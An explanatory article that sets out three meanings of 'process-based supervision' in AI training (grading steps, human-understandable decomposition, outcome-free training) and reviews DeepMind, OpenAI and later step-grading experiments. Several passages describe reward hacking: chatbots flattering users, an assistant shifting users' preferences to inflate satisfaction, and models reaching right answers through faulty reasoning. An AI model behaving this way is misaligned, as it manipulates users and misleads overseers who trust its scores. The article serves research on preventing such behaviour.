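# What "process-based supervision" means: three ideas under one name

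## What is process-based supervision, and why does the phrase have several meanings?

Process-based supervision refers to ways of training artificial intelligence (AI) systems in which people judge how a system does its work, not just the result. It is usually contrasted with outcome-based supervision, which trains a system on the final result, whatever steps led to it. Both terms spread among AI safety researchers from 2022 onwards, mostly in writing about language models, the systems that produce text in products such as ChatGPT.

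Researchers have used "process-based supervision" to mean at least three things. Some mean grading each step of a model's work separately. Others mean building a system from small tasks that people understand. Still others mean training a system without letting anything that happens after it acts influence the training. These ideas overlap and have a common origin, but a method can fit one without fitting the others. Anyone who reads that process-based supervision is safe, or that a company has adopted it, needs to know which one the writer means.

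### How training signals work

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes them a little at a time. The training signal is the information that determines the direction of each change. In the simplest case, the signal is an example of human writing, and training makes the model more likely to produce the same text. In reinforcement learning, the model first acts, for example by writing a sentence or clicking a button, and then receives a number called the reward. Training makes actions that earned a high reward more likely.

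Most work takes more than one action. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues explain in *MONA* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a training method of that name, ordinary reinforcement learning aims to maximize the expected sum of present and future rewards. Training therefore makes an early action more likely if it led to a large reward later, even if the action earned nothing by itself. Passing credit backward in this way is how a chess program can learn to sacrifice a piece for a win many moves later.

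A model in training produces far too many outputs for people to mark them all, so developers collect human judgements on a sample and train a second model, a reward model, to predict those judgements. They can then use its scores to pick the best of several attempts or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

A language model can also write out its working before it answers, which gives supervisors something to judge besides the answer. Researchers call this working the model's chain of thought, and it need not match what goes on inside the model. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, another DeepMind paper, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) warn that most of the reasoning happens in the network's internal activations. Still, people can read and mark a written step, which they cannot do with raw activations.

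Safety researchers are interested in process-based supervision because of reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores highly on the training signal but is not what the designers wanted. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of chatbots that learn from human ratings to tell users what they probably want to hear. Uesato and colleagues imagine a more worrying case, in which an assistant that learns from total user satisfaction gradually shifts its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The satisfaction scores would rise, and nobody looking at them would notice the problem.

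### Judging the result and judging the work

Suppose a person asks an AI assistant to review the evidence on whether iron supplements would help them. This example comes from *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an April 2022 post by Ought, a research organisation that was then building an AI research assistant called Elicit. To do this well, the assistant would first establish what kind of iron and what benefits the person has in mind. It would then search for papers and keep only the relevant, well-designed ones with a low risk of bias. Finally, it would combine those papers into an answer or, if none were left, broaden the question and search again.

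A supervisor who judges results could compare the assistant's conclusion with that of a trusted medical panel, or wait six months and ask the person how they feel. A supervisor who judges the work instead examines the assistant's search and its choice of studies, and can do so before anyone takes a tablet.

Outside AI, people commonly trust work because of how it was done. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules well and its deployment followed a well-understood plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold in space. People also rely on the process for forecasts decades ahead and for much policy advice, where results arrive too late to train on, if they arrive at all.

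The drawback of judging the work is that the judge must understand it. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design. A program can improve a chip layout by measuring power consumption and area, even if no one understands why one layout beats another, whereas judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. Their rule of thumb is to judge outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and to judge the process elsewhere. Advice about iron supplements has no such measure, because a person may feel better for many reasons unrelated to the advice.

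### Three meanings, one example

**Step grading** means judging each intermediate step of a model's work separately for correctness or quality. The assistant writes out its review, and a person, or a reward model trained on people's marks, grades it line by line. The grader marks the choice of search terms right because they were sensible, then marks a later step wrong because the assistant describes a survey as a randomised trial. These marks are used in training. Step grading doesn't limit how the assistant arrives at its text, and the trainers can also use the final conclusion.

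**Human-understandable decomposition** concerns how the assistant is built. Its designers split the review into small jobs: one component turns the question into searches, another decides whether a study randomised its participants, and another writes the summary. Each component learns its job from human demonstrations or feedback. People trust the review because they know what each component is for and how the components combine. Tuning the whole chain at once to produce summaries people like better would undermine this basis for trust, because Ought argues that the components would soon stop having a meaning of their own.

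**Outcome-free training** is the rule that no training signal may depend on what happened after the model acted. The assistant may be a single model that nobody can see into. An overseer judges how good its proposed action looks before it is carried out, and this judgement, called approval, is the training signal. Nobody trains the assistant on whether the person who took the iron got better. The overseer may still think hard about the future. In *MONA*, a blog post about their own method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah would allow thousands of hours of research into the likely effects of a single action, so long as nobody checks the real effects and feeds them back. The rule also excludes passing credit from later steps back to earlier ones, so a good mark for the assistant's summary can't reinforce its earlier choice of search terms.

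### Four definitions side by side

Four publications from 2022 and 2023 did most to establish the vocabulary. Two are Ought's post and the DeepMind paper on maths problems. The third is *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (August 2022), a post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The fourth is OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced results on competition-style maths problems. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes Karnofsky's short description of process-based supervision and works out the details after a long exchange with him.

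| Source | Name used | Definition | What "outcome" refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought, April 2022 | process-based systems | "built on human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps" | final results, as a target for tuning the whole system |
| Karnofsky, August 2022, through Byrnes | process-based supervision | the AI thinks about what to do next, does it, and repeats; overseers audit some proposals before anyone carries them out | what happens in the world after the AI acts |
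| Uesato and colleagues, November 2022 | process-based feedback | approaches that "supervise each step of the reasoning process, including the last step" | the final answer to a problem |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | process supervision | "rewarding each correct step of reasoning" | the final answer to a problem |

Ought's definition, which begins with the word "built", describes a kind of system, so a person could check whether it applies by inspecting the design. The two definitions from maths research describe a kind of training signal. A large neural network could receive a mark for every line it writes even if nobody understands any of its parts. It would then meet OpenAI's definition but not the first half of Ought's.

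The word "correct" appears only in OpenAI's definition. Uesato and colleagues use the broader "supervise", and they count a model as process-based even if it only imitates worked solutions written by people and nobody marks its own steps. They also include the last step, which in a maths problem is the answer, so their approach treats the answer as one more step to get right.

Ought's definition requires human understanding, and this requirement appears in weaker forms in the maths papers. Uesato and colleagues note that people must understand a task to demonstrate or select good steps, and OpenAI speaks of a chain of thought "endorsed by humans". Karnofsky's version has no such requirement. Byrnes describes an AI that brainstorms unobserved for five hours and then proposes sending an email. This counts as process-based supervision in Karnofsky's sense, provided the AI had no internet access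 or contact with people during those hours. He cares that the overseers judge the email before anyone sends it, and that their judgement changes only the thinking that led to that proposal.

The meaning of "outcome" also varies. In the maths papers, the outcome is the number at the end of the solution, but in Karnofsky's scheme, a conclusion has no outcome until somebody acts on it. Suppose the trainer in the iron review scores only the assistant's final recommendation, by comparing it with a textbook. This is outcome supervision in OpenAI's vocabulary, but it counts as process-based supervision in Karnofsky's, because the trainer judged the proposal before anyone carried it out.

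### One source, several branches

Despite these differences, the acknowledgements and citations suggest that the groups did not arrive at the phrase independently. Ought wrote that its post contained almost no new ideas and that credit for any new ones belonged mainly to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Jonathan Uesato, who also commented on a draft. Seven months later Uesato was first author of the DeepMind maths paper, which cites Ought's post as an earlier use of the framing. OpenAI presented its work as building on the DeepMind paper. Karnofsky cited Ought's post but, according to Byrnes, got the idea mainly from Christiano.

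Christiano had proposed what he called approval-directed agents. Such an agent chooses the action that a human overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length, rather than pursuing a goal in the world. *In defense of maximization*, an essay on Arbital, a website of technical explanations, describes the central feature: "Approval is given to actions rather than consequences."

That principle is closest to outcome-free training, but it is also related to the other two ideas. An overseer who rates actions has to rate them one at a time, which resembles marking steps. The overseer also has to understand each action, and breaking a large task into small, comprehensible ones is an obvious way to make that possible. Ought's post contains all three ideas, and a reader could take any of them as the main one. The post's one-sentence definition combines task decomposition with the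 supervision of reasoning steps. It later gives the example of an AI adviser for business decisions, where the process-based version imitates choices that look good to a supervisor before the results are known, and the outcome-based version learns from business returns.

Uesato's work spans two of the branches. In the maths paper, he and his colleagues train models on marks for steps, but when they discuss safety they turn to algorithms from 2020, some of them his, that prevent feedback from depending directly on outcomes. They call these "a particularly pure version of process-based feedback". They saw a single spectrum, with marks for maths steps somewhere along it and outcome-free training near the end. OpenAI adopted the marks and the name. In its announcement, it listed as safety benefits that the model follows reasoning people approve of and that the reasoning is more likely to be interpretable.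 It did not mention shielding training from real-world consequences.

The phrase has confused even specialists. Byrnes says it took him many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to understand what Karnofsky meant by it, even though he could ask Karnofsky directly. He first guessed that the method must implicitly rely on limiting how much unseen computation the AI does between steps. He came to think this was wrong about what Karnofsky meant, though possibly right about what Ought meant.

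The same confusion returned in 2025 with the MONA paper by Farquhar and colleagues. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains each action only on its own reward, which comes from an overseer's advance judgement. Byrnes recognised the idea Karnofsky had explained to him, and was puzzled that the paper treated "process supervision" as something else. A co-author replied in a comment on the blog post that it was the same idea. He said he had got it from Christiano or Christiano's writings, and also from Uesato, who he was fairly sure had got it from Christiano. He said one purpose of the paper was to separate the method from "other stuff called 'process supervision'", which includes Uesato's maths paper. The MONA paper cites that work as an example of step-level rewards, which led to reward hacking in MONA's experiments under ordinary reinforcement learning.

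## What does grading a model's intermediate steps involve?

Researchers at DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023 developed most of the method for grading steps. Both groups used maths problems, which suit the method because a written solution divides into lines and a reader can usually tell whether a line is right.

### How DeepMind collected step labels

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems. Each problem has a whole-number answer and a worked solution written by a person. Their language model wrote solutions in the same format, and each line counted as one step.

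Annotators then marked a sample of the model's solutions. For each one, they saw the problem, the human solution and the model's solution, and had to point to the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step contained a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing that step.

The researchers turned this single judgement into a label for every step. They labelled the steps before the first major mistake as correct, and the mistaken step and everything after it as incorrect. If the first major mistake in a six-step solution came in step four, steps five and six were labelled incorrect too, even if their arithmetic was fine. A label therefore records whether the solution is still sound at that point, which can differ from whether the step is right by itself.

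Annotators produced 9,856 step labels for 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. Human marking was expensive, so the researchers reserved it for hard problems, where the model's most common answer was wrong. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test for annotators, and the researchers later discarded the work of four who disagreed with the others too often. The remaining annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time. The researchers at first also asked annotators to rewrite the faulty step, but found it hard to explain precisely what a good correction should look like.

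### Two graders and two ways to use them

The researchers used the labels to train a process-supervised reward model (PRM), which they compared with an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM). Both are language models that read a solution and predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. The PRM learns from the annotators' labels, while the ORM learns from labels that depend only on the final answer. Every step is labeled correct if the final answer matches the reference and incorrect otherwise, so nobody has to read the solution to produce the ORM's labels.

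The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual training rule for a PRM. Let p be the probability that the grader assigns to a step being correct, and let y be the step's label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The grader's penalty for that step is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

When a grader gives a step a 90% chance of being correct, the penalty is about 0.1 if the step is labeled correct and about 2.3 if it is labeled incorrect. Training lowers the total penalty over all steps. An ORM can use the same formula, with the label y copied from the verdict on the final answer, so the two graders can have the same design and differ only in the source of their labels.

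The DeepMind researchers used their graders both to select solutions and to train the model. For selection, they left the model unchanged and had it write 96 solutions to each problem. The grader estimated how likely each solution was to be correct. The system added up these estimates for each final answer, took the answer with the highest total, and returned the highest-scoring solution that reached it.

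The researchers trained the model with expert iteration, in which the model writes many attempts, the trainers keep the best, and the model learns to imitate those. They tried several rules for deciding what to keep, including keeping solutions with the right final answer and keeping the complete solution that the ORM scored highest.

In the PRM version, the model worked line by line. It generated 96 candidates for each step, the PRM picked one, and the model continued from there until it gave an answer or reached 15 steps. The researchers treated each step as its own episode, the period over which reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a later step's score did not affect which earlier step the PRM picked. Grading steps does not require this training choice.

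### Right answers for wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues measured final-answer error, the share of test problems a system gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one wrong step. They estimated trace error by having annotators read solutions to 200 correctly answered problems for each system.

| How the model learned | How the system chose a solution | Final-answer error | Wrong reasoning behind right answers |
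|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human working | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Training on final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human working | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitating human working, then training with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two systems got almost the same number of answers right, but the one trained on final answers used faulty reasoning to reach them much more often. One of its solutions shows how this can happen. The task is to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask two times every time he goes out and goes out three times a day.

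The model correctly multiplied three outings by two masks to get six masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and answered 12. Both statements are nonsense, but 12 is the right answer. A trainer who checks only final answers would reward the whole solution. Under the DeepMind labelling rule, the first line counts as correct and the line with the two false statements counts as incorrect. The final answer also counts as incorrect because it comes after a major mistake.

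The researchers chose this example because it was bad. The trace error rates are less certain than the final-answer rates because annotators found it harder to agree about mistakes that didn't make the answer wrong. If a solution counts as faulty only when both annotators objected, trace error is 4.8% for the imitating model and 7.9% for the one trained on final answers. If one objection is enough, the rates are 18.0% and 31.7%. The imitating model does better either way, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on how strict the marking is.

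Neither of the first two systems was trained on grades for individual steps, so the evidence for step grading is in the lower half of the table. There, selection by the PRM cut trace error from 11.4% to 3.5%. Selection by an ORM cut it to 4.4%, apparently because the ORM had also learned to check steps. Further training with the PRM slightly improved final answers but did not clearly improve reasoning.

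### OpenAI's larger experiment

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) reported the experiment that OpenAI announced in May 2023. The experiment used a stronger model (GPT-4), many more human labels, and a harder set of competition-style problems called MATH.

Their annotators labeled each step positive, negative, or neutral. Positive meant the step was correct and reasonable, and negative meant it was incorrect or unreasonable. Annotators could choose neutral for ambiguous cases, such as a step that was subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. The researchers could decide later whether to count neutral steps for or against a solution.

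As in the DeepMind work, the useful labels ended at the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues did this partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. If a solution is correct, a PRM and an ORM both learn that every step is right. If it is wrong, both learn that it contains a mistake, but only the PRM learns where.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. That is roughly 80 times as many labels as DeepMind collected. The researchers preferred to show annotators solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM had to have misjudged at least one step in each of these, which the human labels could correct. In a smaller trial, this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

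To compare the graders, the researchers had a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Each grader picked the solution it rated highest, and the researchers checked whether its final answer was right. The PRM's picks were right on 78.2% of the problems and the ORM's on 72.4%. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

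The PRM multiplied its step scores to get a single score for each solution. If it gives four steps a 99% chance each of being correct and a fifth step a 20% chance, the whole solution scores about 19%, so one doubtful step can give an otherwise good solution a low score. Multiplying also lowers the scores of long solutions, since 20 steps at 97% each give only about 54%.

The comparison was not entirely fair, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. The ORM had learned from about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, and the PRM's solutions had been chosen to be instructive. They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the graders learned from identical sets of solutions, labeled by the large PRM instead of human annotators. The small PRM still beat the ORMs at every dataset size. This makes it more likely that the step labels themselves caused the improvement, although a model had supplied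 them.

OpenAI's experiment used a single fixed model to write all the solutions at each scale and did not train that model with reinforcement learning. Lightman and colleagues use "process supervision" to mean "the supervision given to the reward model". But OpenAI's announcement presented the method as directly training the model that writes the reasoning.

The results show that a PRM is good at picking correct solutions from a large set, but not how a model's reasoning would change if it were rewarded for high PRM scores. A model in training might learn which kinds of step the PRM wrongly accepts, which a fixed model cannot do. DeepMind's experiment did train the model that writes the solutions on step grades, but only on easier problems and with a weaker form of training, in which the model imitates selected steps.

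### Who or what gives the grade

The definition of step grading leaves open where the grades come from. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides the sources of training data into human annotation, automated supervision and mixtures of the two. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes recent step graders that learn from formal verification tools (programs that check reasoning against strict rules). Its own method uses programmed checks instead of a learned grader.

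Some developers derive step grades from final answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes scoring a step by how often continuations from it reach the reference answer. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a step grader by rewarding it based only on how it grades the final answer.

The source of a grade affects how well it measures the quality of reasoning. Bista (2026) warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that a process reward model (PRM) may reward steps that look plausible but aren't valid, so that the model being trained learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable. A programmed check avoids that weakness but may test for something narrower than good reasoning.

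In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, for example, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. A program compared the model's intermediate calculations with those in the human solution. The reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the human one.

The model trained with this reward answered 63.73% of the test problems correctly, against 53.75% for a model rewarded only for right final answers. However, on a sample of 45 problems, the step-rewarded model produced logically valid working for 22% of them, against 40% for the answer-rewarded model. Its solutions also differed more in length from the human ones. The paper's abstract claims that step rewards improve reasoning, but the results in its table suggest the opposite.

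The comparison is between about ten valid solutions and 18 in a sample of only 45 problems, and the model was very small. Still, the result is nearly the reverse of DeepMind's, where supervising the working improved the reasoning and left final answers much the same. This is probably because the program could check whether a number matched but not whether the sentence around it made sense. It could have given the face-mask solution full marks, since a correct solution would also contain the numbers six and 12.

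### Whether final answers count too

Training can also combine step grades with final-answer rewards. Palandye and colleagues tried three mixtures. With 90% of the reward from steps and 10% from the final answer, the model answered 61.10% of the problems correctly and gave valid working on 60% of the sample, the best reasoning of any system they trained. With the proportions reversed, it answered only 49.30% correctly, worse than with no step reward. The researchers suspect the two signals conflicted.

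*VeriGate* (2026) explains why many researchers want both final-answer checks and step grades. A check on the final answer is reliable where a trustworthy checker exists, but it doesn't show which steps helped. A PRM gives more detailed feedback, but it is a trained model that can be biased or open to reward hacking. The paper therefore aims to add step grades while keeping the reliable check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* mentions a method for code that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct.

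The two founding experiments also used final answers, so grading steps does not by itself keep results out of training. DeepMind's PRM started as a copy of its ORM because there were too few human labels to train it from scratch. OpenAI first taught its model the line-by-line format using solutions that had reached the right answer, and it used wrong final answers to choose which solutions to show annotators.

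### Whether later marks affect earlier steps

Trainers must also decide whether the mark for one step affects the reward for other steps. Suppose the AI assistant reviewing iron supplements chooses sensible search terms, selects relevant papers, wrongly describes a survey as a randomised trial, and writes a clear summary. A grader that judges each step by itself gives marks of 1, 1, 0 and 1. The reward for choosing the search terms depends on how the trainer combines these marks.

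| How the trainer uses the marks | Reward for the search terms |
|---|---|
| Each step gets only its own mark | 1 |
| Each step gets the sum of its own and all later marks | 3 |
| Each step gets the lowest of its own and all later marks | 0 |
| The whole solution gets one score, the share of correct steps | 0.75 |

DeepMind's PRM training belongs in the first row because it treated each step as a separate episode. Summing the marks is the usual approach in reinforcement learning. *C3* (2026), a paper on models that search for information over several turns, uses it in one of its comparison methods. That method penalises the turn where the bad behaviour occurred, but training calculates each turn's credit from a total that includes the penalty, so an earlier turn can lose credit because of a later one.

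*Stop Summation* (2025) argues for using the lowest step mark rather than the sum of the marks. Adding up marks makes long solutions look valuable simply because they have more steps, and the paper links this to reward hacking. In its example of a faulty solution, the lowest-mark rule still passed credit back to earlier steps. It made every step less likely, and reduced the likelihood of the first incorrect step the most.

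Palandye and colleagues used a program to grade each step separately, then combined the grades into one score for the solution. Their training algorithm uses only this score, which it compares with the scores of other attempts at the same problem. It therefore reinforces or discourages all the steps in an attempt together, whether they are good or bad.

### The standard meaning in machine learning

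Recent textbooks and papers mostly use "process supervision" to mean grading a model's intermediate steps. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as applying training signals at the level of steps, and presents it as a remedy when it is hard to tell which step caused a failure. Bista defines a process reward as one that scores intermediate steps, and lists it alongside outcome rewards and hybrids of the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sums up a process reward model (PRM) with the question "Are the reasoning steps sound?" and uses the name only for graders trained on a label for each step.

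*VeriGate* describes outcome and process rewards as two kinds of feedback "that differ in granularity", or how finely they divide the work. Palandye and colleagues also use "granularity" in their title. These definitions do not require people to understand the parts of the system, and they do not rule out learning from what happens after the system acts.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, states the distinction most abstractly. The learner sees the reward for each step under process supervision and only the total under outcome supervision. This definition doesn't depend on what the reward measures, so a program that trades shares and learns from its actual profit after every trade would count as process-supervised, even though each reward is a real-world result.

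## Is a step grade still process-based if it is computed from final answers?

Many step labels for maths solutions resemble the trading program's profits in that they arrive at every step, but each is a result. Since 2023, researchers have often computed step labels from the problems' known answers to avoid the cost of human marking.

### How final answers become step labels

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method. It defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer." To label the third step of a solution, for example, the researchers give a language model the problem and the first three steps, and have it finish the solution eight times. A program then compares the eight final answers with the known one, and nobody checks whether the step itself is right.

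If six of the eight continuations reach the known answer, the step's soft estimate is 6/8, or 0.75. Its hard estimate is 1, because a step gets 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard estimates for convenience, and found that using soft estimates instead made little difference to how well it picked solutions.

Both estimates measure how well a particular model does from that step onwards. Suppose a step contains an arithmetic slip that the model usually corrects later. If six of eight continuations still reach the answer, the wrong step scores 0.75. A correct step scores only 0.125 if it leads into a difficult argument that the model completes once in eight tries. The hard estimate labels both steps as good. In the face-mask solution, nearly every continuation would presumably repeat the number 12 once the model had written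 it, so the nonsensical line would score close to 1.

The labels were still useful for training. Wang and colleagues used their PRM to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH problems. Training with an ORM instead raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%.

### How accurate the labels are

Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard estimate was right 86% of the time. More continuations made it less accurate, because wrong steps had more chances to lead to the correct answer by luck. If a model recovers from a certain mistake one time in ten, the chance of at least one recovery is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight.

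Agreement was lower on the competition problems in PRM800K. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write the continuations, and the resulting labels matched the human ones for only 61% to 67% of steps. They argue that whether a step is correct shouldn't depend on which model finishes the solution. To address this, they used another language model to find continuations that succeeded only by revising the step being graded, and counted those as failures. This improved the labels from all seven models, though accuracy never exceeded 71%.

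*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares graders trained on three kinds of label. In one test, the graders had to find the first mistake in a solution or recognise that there was none. The F1 score for this test, out of 100, combines accuracy on faulty and faultless solutions. In the other test, the graders had to pick the best of eight solutions, and they succeeded if the solution they picked had the right final answer.

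| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first mistake (F1) | Right answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations that reach the answer | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human judgement | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order is reversed in the last column, but the differences there are small, and taking the most common answer did better than all three graders (66.2%). The first test shows a much clearer difference between the graders. On that test's solutions with a right answer but a faulty step, a grader trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the mistake 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the grader trained on human labels.

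Zhang and colleagues conclude that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas continuations estimate the chance of future success, which is called a value in reinforcement learning. For their own PRM, they kept only the examples where the continuations and a language model's judgement agreed on where the mistake was.

### Newer ways to compute step scores

Finishing every partial solution eight times takes a lot of computation. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls the approach infeasible for agents, which act over many steps in an environment that changes as they work.

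Tree search makes more use of each continuation. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) describes Monte Carlo tree search as repeatedly selecting a branch, extending it, simulating the rest and passing the reward back along the branch. A step's score can therefore draw on every continuation that passed through it.

Other methods score progress. *DeltaTTG* (2026) trains a model to estimate how much more text an agent must produce to finish its task, then uses changes in that estimate to divide credit for the final result among the steps. *SPRM* (2026) uses ideas from cooperative game theory to estimate how much each step contributed to the result.

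A third group of methods infers step scores from a model trained only on answer labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* gives the example of PRIME, which needs no separate step annotation. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that these methods give an ORM a special mathematical form, so that its scores for partial solutions also yield step rewards.

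*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* does without a reward model altogether. It compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, and scores each token (a word or part of a word) by

log(probability after training) − log(probability before training)

If training raised a token's probability from 20% to 40%, its score is log 2, or about 0.69. A step's score is the sum of its token scores. This score reflects whatever reward the developer used in training, which may or may not be based on final answers.

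### What a grader learns from final answers

DeepMind's ORM is similar to these methods, despite its name. Its training label for each step is whether the solution's final answer is correct. Math-Shepherd would give the same label if it used the rest of the solution as its only continuation. Using one continuation per step is therefore usually called outcome supervision, while using eight is called process supervision. *AutoPSV* (2024) shows that an ideally trained ORM's score for a partial solution estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and it uses changes in that score to label steps.

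Even so, DeepMind's ORM learned something about the steps themselves. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions on held-out solutions agreed with step-correctness labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

Their explanation is that recognising a correct step is easier for the ORM than working out the answer internally and checking it. Another likely reason is that final-answer labels mark the correct opening steps of a failed solution as incorrect, and a grader given only those steps can't predict the failure.

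This made the ORM's scores a better training signal than the final answers alone. For a model that had seen only five worked examples, 12.4% of right answers had faulty reasoning after training directly on final answers, compared with 5.5% after training on the ORM's scores.

Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to maths, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Elsewhere, bad behaviour may improve the result, and an ORM trained on user satisfaction could learn to score manipulation highly. Even in maths, a right answer may be a less reliable sign of correct steps on harder problems, where Zhang and colleagues found that right answers with faulty working were more common.

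Fan and colleagues rely on a similar condition when they reward their step grader only for its final verdict. They expect its step judgements to improve if it has to check the steps to get that verdict right.

### When totals are enough to learn from

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* argues mathematically that learning from outcomes is less wasteful than it looks. The learner has a fixed collection of recorded attempts at a task. Every step has a true reward, but the records show only each attempt's total. This is like working out a shop's prices from receipts that list the items but show only the total. One receipt reveals little, but many with different combinations of items can reveal the prices.

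The learner does this by choosing the step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals. It can then fill in the missing rewards and use any method designed for step rewards. When it uses the estimated rewards to predict how well a new way of acting will do, its error is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps per attempt, n is the number of recorded attempts, N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage, which is the most that the new way of acting could over-represent any action in any situation, compared with the records.

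Outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors", meaning that the number of attempts needed for the same guarantee does not grow exponentially with the number of steps, as long as C stays the same. Doubling the steps may require about eight times as many attempts.

Earlier analyses suggested exponential growth because they compared whole attempts. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, the new way of acting chooses a certain action twice as often as it appears in the records, and these choices don't affect which situations arise. The full sequence of those actions is then 2^20, or about a million, times as common as in the records. The new proof shows that the ratio at each step, which is only two here, is enough.

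The guarantee holds only if the records cover the situations that matter, the candidate reward functions include the true one, and the outcome equals the sum of the true step rewards.

For language models, if a "situation" is all the text written so far, only one path leads to each situation, so step-by-step coverage becomes as demanding as coverage of whole attempts. The paper acknowledges this for a popular method that trains models token by token. C can then be so large that the guarantee has little practical value.

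The data must also be fixed in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that gather their own data by trial. It presents an efficient method for many such problems, but constructs a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes alone takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards.

The assumption about sums matters most for judging reasoning. The face-mask solution's three lines have correctness labels of 1, 0 and 0, while a flawless three-line solution has 1, 1 and 1. Both get the same outcome score because both end in the right answer, so correctness labels do not add up to the outcome score. As *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains, a learner under outcome supervision sees each step but not whether it was correct, and can detect a bad step only through its effect on results. The theorem shows how to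 learn what produces good outcomes, which may include bad reasoning that happens to work.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* also shows a problem with using scores like Math-Shepherd's as rewards. If a trainer rewards each step with the raw chance of success and adds up the rewards, the highest-scoring behaviour may not be the most successful. Progress scores, which in maths solutions are the chance of success after a step minus the chance before it, avoid this problem.

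Suppose the chance of success starts at 50%, then goes to 75%, 25% and 100% as the model writes three steps. The progress scores are +0.25, −0.50 and +0.75, which add up to 0.50, the final result of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.50. The scores therefore split the outcome reward, minus the starting chance, across the steps. The starting chance is the same for every attempt at the problem, so maximising the total progress score means maximising the final result.

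### How often a signal arrives and what it measures

How often a trainer gives feedback and what that feedback measures are separate choices.

| | Measures the final result | Measures the working |
|---|---|---|
| One score per attempt | A check of the final answer | One mark for the soundness of a whole solution |
| One score per step | Math-Shepherd labels, progress scores | Human or model judgements of each step |

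Many machine learning papers use "process" for the whole bottom row. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* distinguishes outcome rewards from process rewards by when the trainer assigns them, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* calls the difference one of "temporal resolution". *DeltaTTG* counts redistributing credit from outcomes as one of two broad kinds of process supervision.

This usage suits research on credit assignment, the problem of finding which actions led to a result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts methods by how finely they divide the work and how they compute the credit. A single score after a hundred steps gives little guidance on which step to change, so a finer signal is useful even if it comes entirely from the result.

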